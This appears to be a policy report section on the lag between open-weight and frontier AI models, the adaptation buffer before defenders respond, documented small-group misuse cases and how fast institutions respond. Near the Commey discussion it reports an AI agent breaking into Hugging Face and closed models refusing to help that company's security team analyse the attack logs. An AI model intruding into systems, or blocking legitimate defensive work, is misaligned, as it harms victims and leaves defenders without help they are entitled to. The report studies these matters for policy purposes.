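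The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, measured the lag in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also warns that hacking tests don't measure the lag in other abilities.

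Two newer measurements cover the end of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's hacking index to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach scores frontier models had achieved earlier.

| Period or date | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
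| January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
| January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo | Raschka |

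The table shows no clear trend. The hacking lag seems to have shrunk and then grown slightly, but AISI and Barry used different tests, so the growth may not be real. Older estimates were less precise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a general lag of four to eight months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of five to 22 months, depending on the task.

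The true lag is probably somewhat longer than the general figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should and so overstate the gap.

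A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. If the best models improve sharply, an open-weight model that had nearly caught up may still be only a few months behind but score much lower. This happened with hacking in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would make similar gains. When AISI and its American counterpart later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

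Press reports from late 2026 disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* says it is, and reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warns that the lag could grow to nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American developers are trying to stop rivals from training models on existing models' answers. On one broad index, the best public closed model scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

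For many small groups, whether a model is good enough for the job matters more than how close it is to the frontier. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk thinks that closed models became far more useful in November 2025 and that open-weight models reached the same level between April and July 2026. That is a lag of five to eight months, although the threshold for "far more useful" is a matter of judgement.

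### What a fixed capability costs

AISI's tests also show that the cost of a given level of hacking ability can fall sharply. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, or about one forty-fifth as much. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, one of the most capable open-weight models, which cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

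A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model completed fewer steps than the others. These estimates use advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. Some of the price difference may also reflect closed-model companies' profit margins rather than technical progress.

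Downloading a model is easier than running it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares the hardware that several releases need. The smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer can provide, and the larger needs a single data-centre chip. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

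Few small groups could run Kimi K3 on their own machines. They can pay a hosting company to run it, and @IT puts the cost at about half that of the closed model Claude Opus 4.8. But the hosting company could refuse a customer, just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. A group that doesn't want to depend on any such company must wait for a model small enough to run on its own hardware, and that may take longer than the lags in the table.

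### The adaptation buffer

Frontier models take more and more compute (the number of calculations used in training), while reaching any fixed level of capability takes less and less. Epoch AI's estimates show both trends. Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, took perhaps 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 had in March 2023, though Epoch AI labels its Grok figure speculative. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, outscored GPT-4 with less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

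In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that these two trends call for different kinds of policy. She accepts that governments can aim some rules at the frontier. Limits on chip exports, for example, only have to affect the few organisations that could build a world-class computing cluster. But a rule aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year, because a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a powerful gaming chip only a couple of years later, she writes. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until officials have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

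Toner therefore opposes trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation indefinitely. She proposes preparing defenses during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. She supports limited restrictions that can lengthen this buffer, such as the current practice of keeping new frontier models closed at first. Better forecasting also helps, because defenders can start preparing before the capability exists.

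The buffer ends on the availability date, which is when the window opens. If defenders start work as soon as a capability appears, then

window = time defenders need − adaptation buffer

If the buffer is six months and the defence takes 18 months to build, the window lasts 12 months. Restrictions that delay the spread by another three months shorten the window to nine months, if defenders keep working in the meantime. If they finish before the buffer ends, there is no window.

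Toner gives examples of what defenders could do, while stressing that she is not an expert in either hacking or biology. Against AI-assisted hacking, they could

- teach the operators of power grids and other essential services what to expect, and help them change their security practices
- build the best available models into widely used security software before attackers have anything comparable
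- plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

Possible defences against biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. Most of this work involves thousands of organisations, so a buffer of four to seven months leaves little time. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not be enough, particularly if AI advances very fast or someone finds a technique that suddenly improves models people have already downloaded.

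### Whom does restriction delay?

Restricting access to AI models gains useful time only if it holds back attackers more than defenders. Commey points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group can steal a closed model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign alternative. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may be unable to do any of these things.

In his model, each group waits a random time before it obtains an adequate substitute for the restricted model. Sophisticated attackers obtain one at a rate λ_S and scattered defenders at a rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D. His baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access whenever λ_S is larger than λ_D.

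If the developer instead releases the model to everyone at once, each group gains only what it would otherwise have lacked. After *t* years, that gain is

expected gain = usefulness × e^(−λt)

If the model has a usefulness of 1 for everyone, then after one year at the baseline rates, its release has added 0.39 to what sophisticated attackers can do and 0.50 to what defenders can do. The gain is close to 1 for opportunistic attackers, who would hardly look for a substitute. Release can therefore be a bad idea if enough opportunists use the model, even when it helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers.

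A developer can also give selected defenders a head start before a public release. This works only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the release date. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, then

chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

In the baseline, defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection, and a four-month head start succeeds about half the time. A one-year head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders instead need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time.

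Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a head start followed by release in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Permanent control's share rose from 8 percent with a narrow range to 32 percent with a wide one. Safeguards deter some casual misuse, so they helped even though sophisticated users can remove them.

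The model therefore clarifies the argument over restriction without settling it. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute
- how long defenders take to get one they can legally use, and at what cost
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers would act only if a model were public, and how much harm they would do
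- how much extra protection wider access would produce, and whether attack or defence makes better use of a model
- how often companies' controls block legitimate defensive work.

The lag between closed and open-weight models cannot fill these gaps, because it is based on when models were released, not when a particular group could use them effectively.

One incident shows that controls on AI models can block defenders, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The company's security team asked closed models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

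### What adaptation consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. It describes a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Its examples include a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, and AI-made fakes in an election.

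| Type of adaptation | Deceptive emails | Election fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly | Hide staff names and contact details | Outlaw election interference and check that social media users are human |
| Defence stops the use from causing harm | Train staff and limit who can open sensitive files | Warn the public and use detection tools |
| Remedy limits the damage afterwards | Keep some false documents on the servers, to mislead a buyer of stolen files | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |

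Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not claim that any works well. The main advantage of adaptation is that it applies whether the attacker used a closed, stolen or open-weight model. It can also let society keep the benefits of open models. But it rarely happens by itself. Pedestrian deaths in Britain have fallen partly because people learned to be careful around cars, but also because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

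### Slow adoption and the lone user

Even if capable models reach small groups within months, people may take much longer to use them well. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan restate their view that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects will arrive slowly. Someone first has to build useful products around a new capability, and organisations then have to change how they work and deal with regulation. Narayanan compares this, in slides for a World Bank talk, to the electrification of factories, which also required firms to reorganise.

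According to Narayanan's slides, 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The figures come from a survey study, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which estimates that this use raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This implies that AI makes people about 25 percent more productive while they use it. The slides are undated, and use may well have grown since.

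Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate that work. However, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

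Firms that already use AI can also switch models quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026, according to figures in @IT. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. A change of supplier also does not show that more firms are using AI.

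These figures fit the claim that large organisations adopt AI slowly, but they are weak evidence about small groups. A two-person firm has no departments to reorganise, and someone who intends to break the law does not wait for regulatory approval. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

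The figures also measure how much people use AI, not how well they use it. The skill a person needs may fall as models do more of the work. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 planned and carried out the steps without human help, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11 of 32, and then stalled. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

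Bogaart and colleagues summarise an Epoch AI test that was closer to real conditions. In it, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the weaknesses by studying fixes that Firefox's developers had written but that had not yet reached users. Researchers set up the test, so it doesn't show what a novice could do, but one determined person could afford the attacks.

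In this case slow adoption helped the attacker. The developers had already fixed the weaknesses, but the fixes still had to reach the browser's more than 200 million users. A hospital that takes years to bring AI into its daily work may also be slow to install security updates.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful about defence in the long run. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws faster than people can. Defenders have often made better use of these tools than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. Access to AI could also help defenders more than attackers, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition in which schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face real risks. They want governments to pay for testing and repairs in such places, but doubt that the US federal government is currently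 good at this kind of work.

Even with an AI model, a lone attacker planning a biological attack would have to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from written instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend adding checks at those steps, which would work whichever model the attacker had used. A hacker can do most of the work on a computer, so the time between getting a model and doing harm with it is probably much shorter in hacking.

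## What have small groups done with AI ahead of the response?

Tests of hacking ability measure what a model can do, which may differ a good deal from what people do with it. Four cases that came to light between 2024 and 2026 are documented well enough to examine: an extortion campaign, a fraud against music-streaming services, a lobbying campaign against a clean-air rule, and a company that sells weight-loss drugs. The events are generally clearer than AI's contribution to them.

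### One hacker and 17 organisations

In the summer of 2025, one hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the victims included government bodies, health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. If every victim received one demand, the demands totalled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. The hacker may have earned far less, since victims can refuse to pay. Subscriptions that included Claude Code cost $20 to $200 a month, although a heavy user could spend more.

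Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that such an operation might otherwise have needed a team of skilled people, according to OODA Loop. He was talking about sophisticated criminals, so the case does not show that a beginner could have done the same. Another case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) is better evidence about beginners. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a seller with only basic coding skills relied on AI to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

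Extortion was already illegal, so the gap was in controls on the AI tool. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and tightened its filters, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*. Anthropic probably responded within weeks of the first theft, but its response would not have stopped someone running an open-weight model. People also kept trying to misuse Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking, scams, surveillance and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the public evidence on these cases comes from Anthropic, which has commercial reasons to show that its model is capable and that its monitoring works.

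### Songs that almost nobody heard

Michael Smith, of Cornelius, North Carolina, used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs, uploaded them to streaming services and had automated programs play them billions of times. The songs had almost no human listeners, but the services paid him royalties for the plays, which diverted money from other artists.

On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. He also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, or about $1 million for each year of the scheme. When prosecutors indicted him, they put the theft at $10 million, GZERO Media reported at the time.

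AI mainly helped Smith by supplying a large number of songs. The Washington Times (2026) explains that he needed them because a streaming service would have noticed an abnormal number of plays for a single song. Two billion plays spread over 200,000 tracks come to only 10,000 each.

The songs did not have to be good, because programs were playing them, which may be why Smith could start so early. The scheme ran from 2017 to 2024, according to court filings described in Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*, so it began about five years before the release of ChatGPT. The automated plays did not depend on AI-generated music, so someone who owned a large catalogue of ordinary recordings could have run the same fraud.

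The services had no reliable way to tell whether the thousands of accounts playing Smith's music belonged to people. Fraud law applied from the start, but prosecutors did not indict him until 2024, about seven years after he began.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against new rules for gas furnaces and water heaters. Under the rules, manufacturers, distributors and installers would have paid fees starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district had spent nearly two years on the rules and estimated that they would prevent almost 2,500 premature deaths.

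Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). A board agenda item typically attracts no more than five comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises its advocacy software as AI-powered. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the campaign approached more than half a million people from the company's database. If each email came from a different person, about 4 percent of those approached responded.

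It is uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger denies that it did, but says other campaigns use CiviClick's AI to write emails. He would not explain how the campaign produced the messages, citing confidentiality agreements. When the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested those three might have forgotten. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of senders who would deny sending one could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

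Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an earlier version of the same story, notes that a US attorney had threatened to challenge the rules in court. About 250 people also joined the meeting to speak for or against the rules, and Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. Two members switching sides would have changed the result, so the emails could have been decisive without being the main cause.

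Klink did not say who paid for the campaign or how much it cost. A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area gives some idea of the money available. It used a platform called Speak4, and ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not written the letters sent in their names. The business group behind it denied using AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company gave the group $150,000, though the group may not have spent all of it on the letters. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes.

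These campaigns may have needed few staff, but their backers were not necessarily small groups. Klink is also a partner at one of California's largest lobbying firms, whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company.

California already had a law against bots that deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but it didn't cover bots used to influence a vote by an air board. Soon after the newspaper's report in February 2026, Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill, SB 1159. It forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). It also lets agencies treat messages from bots differently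 from messages from people.

The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to the legislation tracker GovBuddy (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost 19 months after the board's vote, according to the law firm Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). However, the three people who knew nothing about their emails would have had the same complaint if a person had written the messages. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the letters, the new prohibition might not have applied to his campaign. Older fraud law might have applied. Canary Media reported that advocates had asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation at that point.

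### Medvi

In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that one person using AI would build a business worth more than $1 billion. On 2 April 2026, the *New York Times* presented Medvi as an example. Medvi sells weight-loss drugs online and has two full-time employees, its founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother Elliot, according to Drug Discovery and Development. Gallagher started the company at home with $20,000 and used AI to write its software and answer customers. It had sales of $401 million in 2025 and was on course for $1.8 billion in 2026, according to Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*. Altman's prediction was about a company's value, so these sales figures don't prove it right.

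The number of employees also makes the business look smaller than it was. Moneywise describes Medvi as a middleman. Other companies did much of the work, including OpenLoop, which supplies services to telehealth firms. Outside marketers ran many of the advertisements. By 2025, Medvi could easily have afforded more staff. Paying 100 people $80,000 each would have cost $8 million, or 2 percent of that year's sales. AI probably mattered more at the start, when Gallagher had $20,000 and would otherwise have needed to hire a programmer.

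AI also seems to have helped with Medvi's advertising, in ways that drew complaints. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait of AI-created GLP-1 e-prescriber* describes AI-generated video testimonials and advertisements featuring doctors who did not exist. It cites a count of 5,000 Medvi campaigns in Meta's advertising library.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, had sent Medvi a warning letter before the *New York Times* profile appeared. In its defence, Medvi pointed out that the FDA had sent such letters to dozens of companies in September 2025 and February 2026. Futurism, which has criticised the company, confirms this. Misleading drug advertisements were therefore a problem across the industry, and existing law already covered them. AI also did little to create the market. Shortages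 of the branded drugs that began in 2022 had let pharmacies make and sell copies, which middlemen like Medvi could then offer to customers.

A warning letter is a request that a company correct a violation, and it does not impose a fine. The $1.8 billion projection came after the letter, so the letter had not yet had an obvious effect on the company's prospects.

### How the responses compare

The table gives the first response in each case. The technology was available before the dates of first use, so the time between the two columns is shorter than the full window.

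| Case | People | Known spending | First known use | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | One hacker | None published | Summer 2025 | Anthropic bans the accounts, by August 2025 |
| Streaming fraud | Smith and at least one other conspirator | None published | 2017 | Indictment under existing fraud law, 2024 |
| Clean-air comments | A consultant and a software company | None published | By June 2025 | New state law, September 2026 |
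| Medvi | Two employees, plus contractors | $20,000 to start | By 2025 | FDA warning letter under existing law, by April 2026 |

Only the comment campaign led to a new law. In three of the cases, nobody had checked whether people were real. Streaming services paid for plays by accounts with no real listener, the air district received emails whose supposed senders denied writing them, and Medvi's advertisements showed invented doctors. All of this was possible before capable AI, but someone had to write each letter or film each testimonial. AI can produce thousands of different ones with little human work, and these are usually harder to spot than copies.

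### More code, few more releases

Even when AI greatly increases how much people produce, it may improve their results much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They looked at three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own.

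They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because a non-adopter from the same year might have been using AI privately. They compared how each pair's activity changed. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations.

| What they measured | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the expected level |
|---|---|
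| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding when it is ready. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* while human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

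[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how much the stage relies on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21 percent, and a tenfold increase would raise it by 26 percent. Even unlimited code could not raise output much further, because nobody would have time to review it all.

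The study was not an experiment, so adopters may have differed from the earlier developers in ways that the matching missed. This is less likely because adopters and controls followed similar trends beforehand. But a 2025 randomised trial cited in the study found that AI agents slowed experienced developers by 19 percent. The main data cover only public projects, so they exclude software that companies write for internal use.

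That exclusion matters for small groups because people who build tools for their own use can skip many of the later stages. AI may therefore help them more than the 30 percent suggests. Gallagher, for example, wrote software to run his own company, and the extortionist didn't need to release anything to the public.

### Novices in a laboratory

Physical work can limit AI's usefulness too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

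The researchers gave 76 participants ordinary internet access. The other 77 also had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

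The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it does not rule out a useful one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few participants did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is also limited as evidence about a real attempt. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an outsider would have to obtain. But participants could use AI only during four-hour sessions, and many were not very good at getting help from it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Developers have released much stronger models since August 2025, so the result is not a reliable guide to what novices could do now.

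### The failures that go unreported

Hong and colleagues counted everyone who failed, which rarely happens outside research. Someone who heard only from the four AI users who completed the central tasks might credit the models, without knowing that five people had completed the same tasks without AI.

People usually publicise their use of AI when it has succeeded. Klink took credit for the email campaign in a sponsored article, and Gallagher called Medvi "the fastest growing company in history" on LinkedIn. Prosecutors and Anthropic reported schemes that were large enough to attract attention. A consultant has little reason to pay for an article about 20,000 emails that a board ignored, and a would-be extortionist who never gets into a network may leave no trace.

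App stores are a useful exception because they keep a record of unpopular apps. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

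## Does AI outpace the usual institutional response?

On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's public release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The European Union's AI Act includes rules for makers of the kind of model behind ChatGPT, but those rules did not apply until August 2025. Whether AI outpaces institutions therefore depends partly on which response one counts.

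### An attempt to measure the lag

Few people have tried to measure systematically how quickly institutions respond to AI. A self-published analysis from 2026 covers six advances, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, self-driving cars and AI that predicts protein shapes. For each one, it lists when China, the EU, Britain and the United States first formally recognised the advance and when their first binding rule took effect.

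Governments often recognised an advance quickly but took much longer to introduce binding rules. China was the fastest in every case where a rule had taken effect. On self-driving cars, for example, China took nine and a half months and the United States took two years. No jurisdiction had a binding rule aimed at the protein models by the end of 2025.

The analysis also gives four response times for ChatGPT. They match the official dates, but the dates mark different kinds of event.

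| Response to ChatGPT | Days after release | What happened on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | About 120 | The order took effect at once |
| China's rules on generative AI | 258 | The rules took effect, 33 days after publication |
| US executive order | 334 | President Biden signed it (President Trump revoked it in January 2025) |
| EU AI Act | 373 | Negotiators reached a political agreement |

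If the EU's clock runs until the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, as China's does, the last figure becomes 976 days.

China also responded faster than the table suggests. The analysis puts China's proposed rules at roughly day 170, but the regulator published the draft on 11 April 2023, day 132. Separate Chinese rules on synthetic media, which covered software that answers questions in text, had taken effect on day 41. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, and the search company Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the generative AI rules took effect. Small groups in China therefore had little time to use a domestic chatbot before the rules took effect, though some reached foreign ones by other routes.

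The analysis has several weaknesses. Six advances in four jurisdictions give at most 24 cases, and many are right-censored. Britain and the United States have no median because too few of their rules had taken effect. The median for China is 10.2 months in one place and 31 months in another, where the analysis apparently merges some of the advances. The cases are also not independent. China's "five-month" response to GPT-4 and its "eight-and-a-half-month" response to ChatGPT are the same set of rules, and the first looks faster only because GPT-4 came out later.

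The cut-off date may explain why responses also seem to speed up over time. The longest completed wait that could be recorded by the end of 2025 was 33 months for an advance from March 2023, but eight years for one from 2017. According to the analysis, the speed-up is probably not real, partly because the AI Act was a response to several older advances at once. The ranking of the jurisdictions is more believable than any of the medians.

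### A fake president on the telephone

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a voice like President Biden's told them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising it. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), which cites NBC News, he hired a street magician to make the recording. The magician told NBC it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

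The calls went out two days before the vote, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services. On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC released a ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), confirming that a 1991 law on automated calls applied to AI voices. The law already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", so the commission only had to decide that a cloned voice was artificial.

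The commission had also begun work on the issue before the scandal. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the commission had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November. The 18 days measure only the time since the scandal. The company ElevenLabs had offered cheap voice cloning since January 2023, so the first official response came more than 12 months after the technology became available.

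The law-firm alert *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that robocalls with AI-generated voices are still legal, but callers must follow the same restrictions as for any recorded message, which generally means getting consent first. This corrects the FCC's announcement that it had made these voices in robocalls illegal.

The ruling played no part in the penalties either. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the commission never accused Kramer, or Lingo, the phone company that carried the calls, of breaking the 1991 law. The commission fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a different law, which forbids callers from faking their number to deceive. Lingo settled for $1 million, half of what the commission first proposed, according to Fortune (2024). New Hampshire charged Kramer with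 voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, according to Connecticut Public's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

The first response in this case came very quickly, a fine followed after eight months, and a prosecution failed after 17 months. A rule specifically for AI calls took longer than the ruling. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) was still a proposal when the government published it that September.

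### Why existing powers act first

The Italian and American responses both relied on laws that apply to an effect regardless of the tool that causes it. Italy's authority used the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data whatever software processes it. Each agency already had staff and penalties, so neither had to wait for a new rule. Biden's executive order similarly used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI companies report on their largest models. China built its generative AI rules on earlier ones for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

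A regulator relying on an existing law can act only on the parts of a problem that the law covers. Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected data and to the lack of an age check. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on 28 April 2023 after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. These changes did not affect what a fraudster in Italy could do with the chatbot.

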